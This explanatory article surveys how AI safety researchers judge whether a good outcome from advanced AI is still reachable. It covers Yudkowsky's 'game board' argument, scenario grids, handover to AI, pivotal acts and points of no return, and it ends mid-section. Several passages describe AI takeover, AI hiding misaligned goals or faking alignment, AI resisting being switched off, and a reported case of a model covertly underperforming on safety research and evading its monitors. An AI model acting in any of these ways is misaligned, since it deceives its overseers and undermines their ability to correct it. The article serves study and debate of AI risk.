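# The AI alignment "game board": how researchers judge which routes to safe AI can still succeed

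## Where the "game board" picture comes from and what goes into it

Some AI safety researchers describe their strategic situation as a "game board". AI companies, governments and researchers are the players, the things they could still do are the moves, and the time left before very capable AI exists is the clock. Some outcomes count as winning and others as losing. Assessing the board means asking whether the position is winnable, which it is if at least one plausible course of action still leads to an acceptable outcome.

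The phrase goes back to an online chat in early September 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the transcript that November. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000 and has written about the dangers of smarter-than-human AI for most of the time since, took questions from a group of invitees that evidently included AI safety researchers. The chat software hid the invitees' names because Yudkowsky wanted to hear what they actually thought.

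One participant asked Yudkowsky how he would reallocate the efforts of the researchers in the room if he were dictator over what they worked on. He first answered that he did not know. "I consider the present gameboard to look incredibly grim," he wrote, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. When a participant asked whether the trouble was mainly technical or mainly a failure to coordinate, he chose technical. In his view, a few cooperating projects or governments could not align a system strong enough to stop the next group from building an unaligned one. "There's no obvious winnable position into which to play the board," he wrote. Nobody can say how best to assign researchers without some idea of the route their work is meant to serve.

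Others have since used the picture, and some have reached different conclusions from Yudkowsky's. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, argues that the political gameboard has changed and made the safety-policy playbook of 2023 obsolete. In early 2026 an essayist on the forum LessWrong asked, in *have we already lost part 2 reasons for doom*, whether the AI safety community had passed the point after which catastrophe is likely and beyond its control, and concluded that it had not.

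Unlike a verdict on a chess position, a verdict on the AI game board can change the situation it describes, because the players read it. In a preface to the transcript, Yudkowsky passed on a reminder from Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, that if people believe AI developers cannot coordinate, they will not try.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do the range of intellectual work that people do. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets the bar at median human performance or better on a very broad set of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every task, though Genewein and colleagues reserve the word for systems that outperform groups of thousands of experts working together for years. Two people who give different dates for superintelligence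 may therefore agree about the technology but define the word differently. Participants in the 2021 chat said "AGI" throughout, even though the system Yudkowsky had in mind could design molecular machinery that no human could check, which is well beyond what the median person can do.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that last case. People can train a weak system by marking its bad answers, but they need another method once they can no longer tell bad answers from good ones.

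A takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) call this "loss of control" and consider it alongside three other catastrophes: misuse by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and the lock-in of a harmful order such as a stable global dictatorship. They separate these risks because a move can lower one and raise another. They judge that a US government project to develop advanced AI before anyone else would carry a low risk of misuse, because centralizing development would limit the spread of dangerous models, but a high risk of the other three.

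Timelines are estimates of when AI of a stated capability will exist. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, calls a takeoff discontinuous if a leading developer goes from automating half of its AI research to having superintelligence in less than a month. If timelines were long and takeoff was discontinuous, governments would have decades to prepare but almost no time to react once takeoff began.

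The case for a fast takeoff usually rests on AI doing AI research. If better AI speeds up the work that makes AI better, capability can grow faster than exponentially. In exponential growth, capability *x* rises at a constant proportional rate, so d*x*/d*t* = *kx*. If the rate itself rises with capability, the simplest case is d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², and *x* becomes infinite at a finite date, *t* = 1/(*kx*₀), where *x*₀ is the starting level. Nobody expects capability to actually become infinite. Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite systems frictions typically bend such a curve into an S long before that date, and that it is unknown where the curve for AI research would bend. Even AI systems doing the research would need chips, energy and time to run experiments.

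Lead time is how long the leading developer could pause and still be ahead of its nearest rival. A developer with a nine-month lead can spend up to nine months on safety work that its rivals skip. If it pauses for longer and its rivals do not pause too, one of them takes the lead.

Computing power, or "compute", comes up in nearly every assessment because outsiders can control it more easily than the other ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it often needs thousands of specialized chips in a data center that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects that a government can keep from a buyer, whereas restricting access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder. Compute is also easy to measure and report, and a few firms dominate several key steps in chipmaking.

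That control is incomplete, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as though they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3, which multiply to 11.25, and they round this down. A government that restricts chips acts directly on the hardware and the spending, but not on algorithms, which are knowledge. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a fixed stock of chips could do after five years what 243 times as many can do today. Restricting chips would probably slow the algorithms as well, since researchers test their ideas on chips, but it would not stop them from improving.

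### What an assessment takes as input

To judge the board, a researcher has to say who the actors are, what they want and what they could do, how hard alignment is, how much time and political will there is, and whether attack or defence has the upper hand. *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), a post written for the research group AI Impacts, covers much of this in setting out ten ways to approach AI strategy. A strategist can start from a threat and look for points where someone could intervene, or start from a theory of victory (an end state and a plausible path to it) and ask what conditions it needs. "Nearcasting", a term from the grantmaker and writer Holden Karnofsky, means assuming that powerful AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's and asking what people should then do. The remaining approaches include making a plan for each actor, setting intermediate goals, working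 out policies in detail, spreading useful ideas, forecasting, and deciding which possible futures are most worth attention.

The actors in Stein-Perlman's post are AI companies, states (especially the United States), nongovernmental bodies such as standard-setters, suppliers of computing power, and the communities that worry about AI risk. The post also lists moves for companies and states. A state can regulate, nationalize companies, fund research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, build up military and cyber capabilities, attack or disrupt foreign projects, share information, and sign treaties. A company can deploy a system or hold it back, do alignment research, publish or keep quiet, tighten its security, open itself to outside auditors, merge with a rival, or promise to stop competing with one and assist it. The list also includes demonstrating a danger in public.

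Stein-Perlman concedes that a list of familiar actions will miss a truly new move, which by definition is not yet part of anyone's behavior. This matters for any claim that a position cannot be won, because nobody has a complete list of moves for AI, unlike in chess, where the rules fix the legal moves and a player can in principle check them all.

Actors' motives are harder to list than the moves available to them. Most strategists assume that companies and countries will race to build the most capable AI. Stein-Perlman observes that on some views, winning the race is bad even for the winner. If so, actors who understood the risk would not want to race, and what they believe would matter as much as what they can do. A participant in the 2021 chat had made the same point, that nobody actually wants an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky replied that many actors would eagerly build one, for profit or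 because it would be "super neat", without expecting it to destroy the world.

Alignment difficulty and political will need to be considered together. Political will is how much cost and delay governments and companies will accept for safety, and the same amount may be ample if alignment is easy but useless if it is very hard. Stein-Perlman expresses this with the "alignment tax", the extra money and time needed to build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Success then requires the relevant actors to be willing to accept more than this tax. Technical research lowers the tax, while persuasion, regulation and treaties raise the amount actors will accept. A company racing alone can spend only as much extra time on alignment as its lead allows, so a treaty that slows its rivals would give it more time.

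The time left before AGI depends partly on the technology and partly on how fast the players use it up. Yudkowsky described this time as a common resource that AI researchers use up by publishing, since each published method brings the next group closer to building the same thing, and each released model does so even more. The researcher who publishes gets the prestige and the salary, while everyone shares the loss of time.

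The balance of attack and defence determines how many careless actors the world can survive. A few reckless developers are only a nuisance if defenders can easily block whatever a badly controlled or malicious AI system might do, but otherwise a single developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Some strategists want to shift the balance toward defence by investing heavily in defensive technology. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this approach because some technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

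The LessWrong essay of early 2026 combines several of these inputs. Its writer had grown more pessimistic since 2024 because companies had loosened their voluntary promises to halt at dangerous capabilities, nobody could now rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028, the most ambitious technical research programs had mostly not succeeded, and the US administration explicitly opposed "AI safety". The writer also regretted that most of the field's talent had gathered in one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic is wrong about a key question, few skilled people elsewhere are left to try something different.

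### Four ways of making the assessment

Researchers combine these inputs in several ways. The simplest is a step-by-step argument from premises to a conclusion. A participant in the 2021 chat summarized Yudkowsky's case this way: the nearest rival is less than two years behind, aligning an AGI takes longer than that, and so at some point a rival who does not care about safety builds an unaligned one. A critic can easily see which premises to dispute, whether the size of the lead, the time alignment takes or the rival's carelessness.

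A grid of variables starts from the uncertainties and combines them. The Centre for Future Generations built one between August 2024 and April 2025. It collected 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, kept nine that seemed reasonably causally independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question with a stated threshold.

| Variable | The answer is "yes" if |
| --- | --- |
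| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably plan and carry out well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards prevent misuse on the scale of a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or a 3% shift in an election |
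| Scalable alignment | Developers know a method that keeps AI systems to their goals even where humans can no longer give accurate feedback |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations |
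| Escalating US-China rivalry | Both governments have launched very large projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have bound themselves to restrict AI development above some threshold |

Nine such questions allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team threw out those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, starting with pairs and triplets of answers. For instance, it dropped an arms race without automated AI research because it reasoned that governments would not make AI a national security priority without the gains from that automation. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines. After outside experts commented, the team published five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), several with alternative endings. The scenarios range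 from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid takeoff.

The team considered assigning likelihoods to the combinations but decided against it, and a combination's absence from the final set does not mean that it is improbable. For example, the team left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models circulate without large-scale misuse. It granted that these were not unlikely but thought misuse more relevant to policy. Events have also begun to answer some of the questions, and each settled answer halves the number of combinations in the grid. By mid-2026, Genewein and colleagues could cite the use of AI to move a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, so the answer to the question about useful agents looks close to yes.

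A detailed scenario follows a single course of events through dates and decisions. For example, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation and not a forecast. The writer of a scenario has to say who acts, when and why, which an argument about "coordination" can leave vague. But every added detail is one more thing that might go differently.

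Finally, researchers ask people for probabilities. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, put the odds of AGI by 2070 at around 85%, in a passage that MIRI placed before the 2021 transcript. One of his reasons was that AI had since managed nearly all the tasks that people fifteen years earlier had cited as proof that AGI was far off, such as basic image recognition and the board game Go. Another forecaster could accept all of his reasons and still estimate 60%.

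## What would count as winning, and when the chance is lost

Researchers can agree on every fact and forecast and still disagree about whether the position is winnable, because they mean different things by winning. One may want superintelligent AI that does what people ask of it. Another may want nobody ever to build superintelligence, and a third would settle for humanity surviving the next ten years.

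Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, sets a demanding goal of "existential security", a condition in which the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that people can plan their future carefully. The intended end state of a theory of victory, which the group calls the "endgame", is a lasting condition of this kind.

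Convergence Analysis wants an end state to last, with an expected time until failure of several hundred or several thousand years. If the yearly chance of failure is a constant *p*, the expected time is 1/*p* years, so even 300 years requires a *p* of no more than about 0.3%. An end state also has to leave humanity's options open, so that a safe but dismal or even mediocre order does not become permanent. It need not make people flourish, as long as they still can. Convergence Analysis does not count nuclear deterrence as an end state, even though no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, because deterrence works only while the leaders who hold the weapons act rationally.

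The strategy for getting there must be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to voluntarily stop at once. It must also tell people what to do, so hoping for luck doesn't qualify. And it should still work if guesses about timelines, takeoff speed or alignment difficulty are wrong. That probably requires a set of conditional plans, such as pursuing one end state if alignment turns out to be easy and another if it turns out to be hard.

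Convergence Analysis discusses three candidates without choosing among them. Under a moratorium, countries jointly prevent anyone from developing AI beyond some threshold. Under an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, enforces that limit on everyone else. Both ideas have forerunners from the 1940s. The physicist Niels Bohr tried to prevent a nuclear arms race through an agreement with the Soviet Union. Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to impose disarmament, through "one or two wars" if necessary.

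The remaining candidate, defensive acceleration, takes its name from an essay by Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Under this strategy, governments and developers would advance defensive technology fast enough to keep defence permanently ahead of attack. The strategy has no nuclear counterpart, because a bomb cannot stop another bomb already on its way. Convergence Analysis thinks defensive acceleration may work better alongside a moratorium than alone, because companies have little commercial reason to favour defence and it is sometimes unclear in advance whether a technology will mainly help attackers.

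### Winnable, likely, feasible and safe for now

A position can be winnable even when defeat is the most likely outcome, for example if the only plausible route left has a 5% chance of working. A good outcome can also come about without a theory of victory. If an unforeseen technical barrier permanently stopped AI progress, humanity would be safe from superintelligence even though nobody had planned it.

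A move is feasible if someone can make it. A government may be able to pass a law requiring companies to publish safety plans, but that law may not lead to any end state. A permanent worldwide ban would lead to one if it held, but no single government can enact it.

The chance to make AI safe can also be lost while AI systems behave better every year, if the danger grows faster than their behavior improves. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, gives his impression that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of their behavior. But he thinks this improvement is too slow for the higher stakes that come with greater capability.

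### Wei Dai's success stories

In 2019 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, noticed that researchers who said they were building "safe" AI had different futures in mind. He collected five "success stories", scenarios in which a line of safety research contributes to a good outcome.

In the "sovereign singleton" story, an autonomous superhuman AI takes over the world and runs it according to human values. A "pivotal tool" is an AI that performs one limited but decisive act and then waits for instructions. A "corrigible contender" has no long-term aims and does what its users currently want. It competes for resources and influence with other AIs, some of them perhaps unaligned. In the "interim quality-of-life improver" story, the world powers limit AI development while researchers work out how to do it safely. Meanwhile, people use weaker AI to cure diseases and solve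 other pressing problems. A project with a lead over its rivals may also use AI as a "research assistant" to extend that lead.

Dai compared the stories on seven criteria. One of them, "reliance on human safety", is roughly how much a story depends on the people in charge being wise and well-meaning.

| Criterion | Sovereign singleton | Pivotal tool | Corrigible contender | Interim improver | Research assistant |
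| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy of the AI | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Difficulty of the safety problems | Very high | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Reliance on human safety | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability lead it needs | High | High | None | None | Low |
| Can give up capability for safety | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Assumes strong global coordination | No | No | No | Yes | No |
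| Only a few people have access | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The ratings are Dai's own judgments, and at least one reader disputed some of them, but the table shows what each story relies on to make room for safety work. The singleton and the pivotal tool need a large lead, and the interim improver needs a treaty. The corrigible contender needs neither, but it has to be as capable as its unaligned rivals, so its makers cannot use any safety measure that makes it less capable. The research assistant needs only a small lead and poses easier safety problems, but Dai treats it as a step toward one of the "more definitive" outcomes.

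### Three partial wins

Delaying a catastrophe from 2030 to 2031 would give billions of people another year of life, which is worth a great deal, but it wouldn't count as winning because the danger would be the same. The delay would make a win more likely only if people used the year for alignment research, a treaty or better defences. Even a ten-year delay, as in *AI 2040*, counts as a win only if it leads to something more lasting.

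An indefinite halt does better. Convergence Analysis holds that a moratorium would guarantee security from AI for as long as it worked and would keep options open, since humanity could lift it once robust safeguards existed. Its success depends on how long it lasts. A halt with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would last 100 years on average. That falls short of the group's standard of several hundred years, though it might be long enough to plan carefully. A halt could also leave other dangers in place, because advanced AI might help against pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. For that reason, if two theories of victory reduced AI risk equally well, the group would prefer the one in which advanced AI arrives earlier.

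The third case is a leviathan, a single government that has aligned AI and no rivals. It could stop everyone else from building unaligned AI, much as Russell hoped that an American monopoly on the bomb would end war. Convergence Analysis suggests that a leviathan is not worth having if the chance that the first AI has bad goals is higher than the chance that a moratorium succeeds without a leviathan. But the chance of bad goals should be compared with the chance that the moratorium fails. Suppose the chance of bad goals is 30% and a moratorium has a 20% chance of success, so an 80% chance of failure. Under Convergence Analysis's rule, the leviathan would not be worth having, even though it has a 70% chance of avoiding disaster.

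Neither number covers what the government itself might do. An AI that perfectly obeys its owners also obeys bad owners, who could use it to make their rule permanent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, made this point about companies in a September 2026 post quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He wrote that if companies did manage to control superintelligence, they would create "the most intense concentration of power in human history". One government with aligned AI would therefore be an end state only if something kept its power in check and let people change course. A check strong enough to do that might also weaken the government's ability to stop people from building dangerous AI.

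### The dispute over handing control to AI

In a fourth case, the AIs are aligned and hold final authority. In late 2026, people began calling support for this outcome "handoverism". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should hand over control to some all-powerful AI, which would then decide the direction of the species. Handing over control goes well beyond letting AI systems do alignment research, which a developer could try while people kept final authority.

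Williams describes the belief as mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members in AI safety. He also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside the AI companies. Such a figure depends heavily on the exact question asked, because a person might favor handover after a century of reflection but oppose it now. Williams says the idea is extremely unpopular with the general public.

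One argument for handover comes from Dai's table, where the sovereign singleton relies least on human safety of the five stories. If the greatest remaining danger is that people misuse aligned AI, then taking the final decision away from people removes it. Competition also favors handover. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, described how in a lecture at Harvard on October 22, which OpenAI published as *The Silent Consensus* with a note that the views are his own. He asked his audience to imagine a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital better than any rival that relies on people. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to give up control. Ball allows that people might benefit tremendously if the machines held them in high regard, but he still opposes the outcome. He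 uses "the silent consensus" to mean the industry's mostly unspoken expectation that human primacy will end.

The dispute became public on November 25, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that executives elsewhere were criticizing a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responding the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wants to surrender human free will. Defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, but he argued on grounds of legitimacy that people should not give up self-government for efficiency, even if those defenders were right. He thought the same argument applied word for word to rule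 by AI.

Amodei distinguished AI that governs from AI that does tasks, such as designing a cancer drug or writing software, which he often welcomes. He made an exception for AI that builds its own successors with too little supervision, which he thought might need limits. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already said its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and was speeding up work on the next model.

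Others in the industry also rejected handover. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a loss of human agency and control, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, disavowed the silent consensus. Williams does not believe Amodei's denial and cites Amodei's essays and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, looked for public statements in which Amodei took the opposite position and found none. The closest he found was a slide in a 2023 company presentation.

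Mowshowitz argues that companies planning to build superintelligence have no stable alternative to handover, whatever their leaders want. He thinks every alternative he knows of is worse or would soon fail, except not building superintelligence at all. Barak has offered one of the more concrete alternatives, in which people would use aligned AI to monitor other AI, keep the aligned AI ahead of any misaligned systems, and prevent those systems from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. But Barak agrees that the present course will not achieve this. His plan needs a cap on the rate of AI progress, and Mowshowitz objects that Barak has no good way to set or enforce one.

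This is a strong criticism of any plan that consists only of gradual improvements in alignment and monitoring. But it does not prove that every form of human control must be unstable, because it rests on the failure of the proposals so far. Handover has a stability problem too. A commenter on the forum post *what success looks like* pointed out that people may mistakenly think an AI is aligned, and that its choices may later diverge from theirs without any dramatic betrayal. If the AI holds final authority, nobody can then correct it.

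If people handed over control but kept the right to take it back, they would still hold the final authority and would only be delegating. An irrevocable handover fails the requirement to keep options open, however good the AI is. In the discussion of Dai's post, alignment researcher Rohin Shah suggested a different order, in which people stay in charge and use AI as a tool while they work out what they value. They would wait until they had done this and fully solved alignment before deciding whether to build an AI that acts on those values without supervision.

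### The point of no return

People can lose the chance to reach any of these end states well before anything looks like a takeover. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. Kokotajlo had career planning in mind. If someone expects superhuman AI in 15 years but the point of no return comes in eight, a plan that takes ten years to produce results is useless.

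Kokotajlo described several ways this could happen. An unaligned superhuman AI might be close to deployment when nobody knows how to align it and other developers are about to build their own. Narrower AI systems might spread through the economy so profitably that safety research falls behind and no government dares to reverse course. Or AI-powered persuasion might divide the public into such entrenched camps that society can no longer discuss AI risk seriously. No AI rules over people in these scenarios, at least at first. He added that influence might decline over several years and that the decline might already have begun.

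One critic objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a means of intervening. In the critic's example, a falling one-kilogram ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. If a net can stop a momentum of *X*, the last moment to catch the ball is *X*/9.8 seconds after its release, so a net twice as strong gives twice as long. It therefore makes no sense to ask for the last moment without describing the net. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that he had defined the point relative to a "we", a group with a certain amount of influence today.

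The date when the chance is lost therefore differs from group to group. A researcher who can only publish papers may run out of useful moves years before a government that can close data centers. Anyone who declares the position lost has to specify which group they mean and which moves they assume it can make.

### Whether there is an endgame at all

Some writers doubt that there will be a decisive contest to win. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any AI seizing it or plotting to. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight, and make and pass on culture. As AI takes over these roles, people lose bargaining power. Elections and consumer choice may continue, but institutions have less reason to respond to them. Losing influence in one area also weakens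 people's influence in others, for instance when companies that earn their money without workers use it to influence the state. Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it, as in the example of Ball's imaginary company.

This is a good objection to the idea that alignment alone is enough to win, because every AI in the scenario may be doing exactly what its user asks. The objection doesn't rule out winning, but it adds the condition that people must keep their power after the economy stops needing their work. Pensioners and shareholders keep power without working today, though they rely on institutions staffed by people who do work. People would also lose power gradually, and while voters still had leverage, they could pass laws that reserve certain decisions for humans or spread the ownership of AI.

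Such laws can put a country at a disadvantage against its competitors, and the remedies can bring back the problem of concentrated power. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, Ball's suggestions included clearer limits on what AI systems may do, confining sensitive information about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalizing the industry. The magazine objected that this would amount to a government-run monopoly.

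Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", doubt the endgame for a different reason. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient. If they are right, there may never be a single moment that settles the outcome, and safety may require continuous work, as public health does.

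Convergence Analysis responds to the view that societies can only ever manage risk by pointing out that any constant yearly risk of existential catastrophe, however small, eventually makes one nearly certain. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving *n* years is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after a century and less than 1% after five centuries.

The answer works only if the risk stays constant. Suppose instead that better institutions halve it every decade, starting from 1% a year. The total chance of catastrophe over all time is then about 18%, and most of it falls in the first twenty years. Continual management can therefore lead to an end state without any decisive moment, provided the risk keeps falling fast enough. This kind of resilience is close to defensive acceleration, and both depend on whether defence can keep up.

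Whether society can adapt in time depends largely on where the danger arises. Hospitals, courts and most companies take years to adopt a new technology, which gives defenders time. But a developer that uses AI to build better AI does not have to wait for them. If automated research leads to superintelligence inside one company, slow adoption elsewhere will not protect anyone, and may leave society's defences unready. If automated research instead stalls on open-ended problems, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think possible, institutions may have decades to adapt.

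## The argument that no winnable position remains

Yudkowsky gave his 2021 argument in pieces, as he answered different questions. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Rivals are between a few months and about two years behind whichever developer leads.
2. Aligning an AI strong enough to stop those rivals takes longer than that.
3. An AI weak enough for people to check its work is too weak to stop them.
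4. No plausible amount of coordination gives the leader enough extra time.
5. Someone careless then builds a system that kills everyone.

Each premise rules out a way of winning. For example, a developer with a ten-year lead might finish the alignment work, and so might one whose rivals had agreed to wait. A critic therefore has to refute only one premise. If each premise were 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five hold would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The premises are not really independent, though, because anyone who expects AI to become dangerous in a sudden jump will find most of them easier to believe.

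### What the leader would have to do

Yudkowsky expected Google's DeepMind to build AGI first. If nobody stole the code at once, another group would build its own about a year later. Even if both groups held back, within another two years or so the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI lab, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that copy code from one another. Restraint by the first three groups would not save anyone if the fourth scaled its system up to a lethal level.

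A leader could try to lengthen its lead through secrecy. Yudkowsky wanted AI companies to let small, vetted teams work without publishing, and one participant in the chat thought this was feasible at DeepMind, OpenAI or a new organization. But Yudkowsky warned that a company cannot wait until the end to start keeping secrets, because by the time it is obvious that a system will scale to AGI, nearly everything a rival needs is already public and the rest takes about three months of work. He also expected that if 150 employees knew an idea, some would mention it in casual conversation.

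Events have mostly supported the premise of a short lead. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model was only about three months behind the best closed ones. The leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so their true lead is probably somewhat longer.

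The leader would have to use that time to stop everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky calls a step this large a "pivotal act". His usual example is an AI that builds microscopic machines to find and destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend doing this. He chose the example as a mild overestimate of the power required, because he thought every real candidate was too politically unacceptable to discuss.

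Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely planning such an act does harm. Rivals who learn of the plan will fear for their property and safety, and will race harder to build powerful AI first. The company will also have to hire people willing to sabotage others, and will struggle to restrain them once they have the technology. One reader of the essay doubted that destroying the chips would work, since governments would treat the company as an enemy and rebuild the factories. To prevent that, the company's AI would have to be able to defeat every army in the world. This is a serious objection to pivotal acts, but it also supports Yudkowsky's view that the task is very hard, because a stronger AI is harder to align.

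### Succeeding on the first critical try

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of 43 "lethalities" that explains why he thinks alignment would take longer than the lead allows. He set a low bar for success and would accept an AI that carries out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible, and guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without that textbook, they have to discover which methods work, and he thinks they will get only one attempt at the stage that matters most.

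Yudkowsky uses "first critical try" to mean the first time anyone runs an AI so capable that it would kill everyone if it were unaligned. Developers can experiment on weaker systems beforehand and learn from what goes wrong, but nobody would survive a failure at the critical level to learn from it. He thinks that either a deadline with unlimited retries or a single attempt with unlimited time would be a grave challenge by historical standards. He expects humanity to face both constraints at once.

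Success with weaker systems might not carry over to more capable ones. Developers can safely train a system on its mistakes only while those mistakes are harmless and easy to recognize, but they then have to rely on that training when mistakes are harmful and hard to recognize. Yudkowsky compares this to training an AI on a lot of arithmetic while also teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may survive on familiar problems, but an AI that becomes good enough at arithmetic will probably drop it, because it conflicts with everything else the AI has learned. He considers willingness to be switched off a similar exception, because an AI can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running.

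He also cites human evolution. Natural selection favored traits that helped our ancestors leave more descendants, yet people invented contraception once they were clever enough. One participant in the 2021 chat expected warning signs at lower levels of capability, so attentive developers could correct a fault before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that a very capable system with the wrong goals would also have a reason to hide them.

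The most detailed reply came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that the first critical try has to succeed, but argued that researchers can learn a good deal before it by building small models of the failures they fear, including AI that pretends to be aligned. Yudkowsky had warned in his list that about half of the problems of superintelligence might appear only after systems start to deceive. Christiano answered that developers who solve deception can then study the later problems, and that failing to solve it would doom them anyway.

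He also doubted that developers will have to make a single large jump from safe systems to dangerous ones. He thought they could keep training as capability gradually rises, improving their evaluation methods along with the system. He considered animal breeding a better analogy than natural selection because developers deliberately shape what they train. If people bred humans for friendliness, and the smartest of the friendly ones kept running the program, he thought the program might not fail until those humans were far more capable than people are today.

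A commenter replied that careful experiments may prevent only the embarrassing failures, and that once systems are dangerous, unforeseen and irrecoverable failures could still occur occasionally. The total risk then depends on how long people must operate such systems before AI assistants finish solving alignment. A contributor to the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* accepted that progress may be gradual until AI can do research on its own, but expected a jump to superintelligence after that unless somebody interrupts it. The case for small steps is therefore weakest when AI takes over AI research.

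Christiano sees that same point as a source of hope, because AI that can double the pace of AI research can probably also greatly speed up alignment research. Suppose the remaining alignment work would take people ten years and the leader is two years ahead. If AI made this work five times faster, it would take two years and finish just in time. But if AI also made the rivals five times faster, they would close the gap in about five months, leaving the leader only a fifth of the time it needs. AI assistance therefore defeats the premise only if it speeds up alignment more than it speeds up the rivals. That could happen if the leader has better AI than its rivals and uses much of it for safety work.

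The dispute also depends on how soon people expect a singularity, meaning explosively fast technological progress. In 2022 Christiano put the chance of one at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. A commenter who expected it sooner argued that a 50% chance by 2030 would also be reason to expect a faster takeoff, fewer useful warnings and less progress in alignment research.

So far AI has developed more as Christiano expected than as Yudkowsky did. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code without first becoming able to build nanotechnology, so alignment researchers have had AI assistance at a stage when, according to the 2021 argument, they would have had almost none. It is less clear whether they can trust that assistance. In "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", OpenAI (November 2026) reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing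 it, and that its monitors mostly missed this. The premise looks weaker than in 2021, but nobody has refuted it. The claim about the first critical try remains untested because nobody has yet run an AI that could defeat humanity.

### Whether AI that people can check is enough

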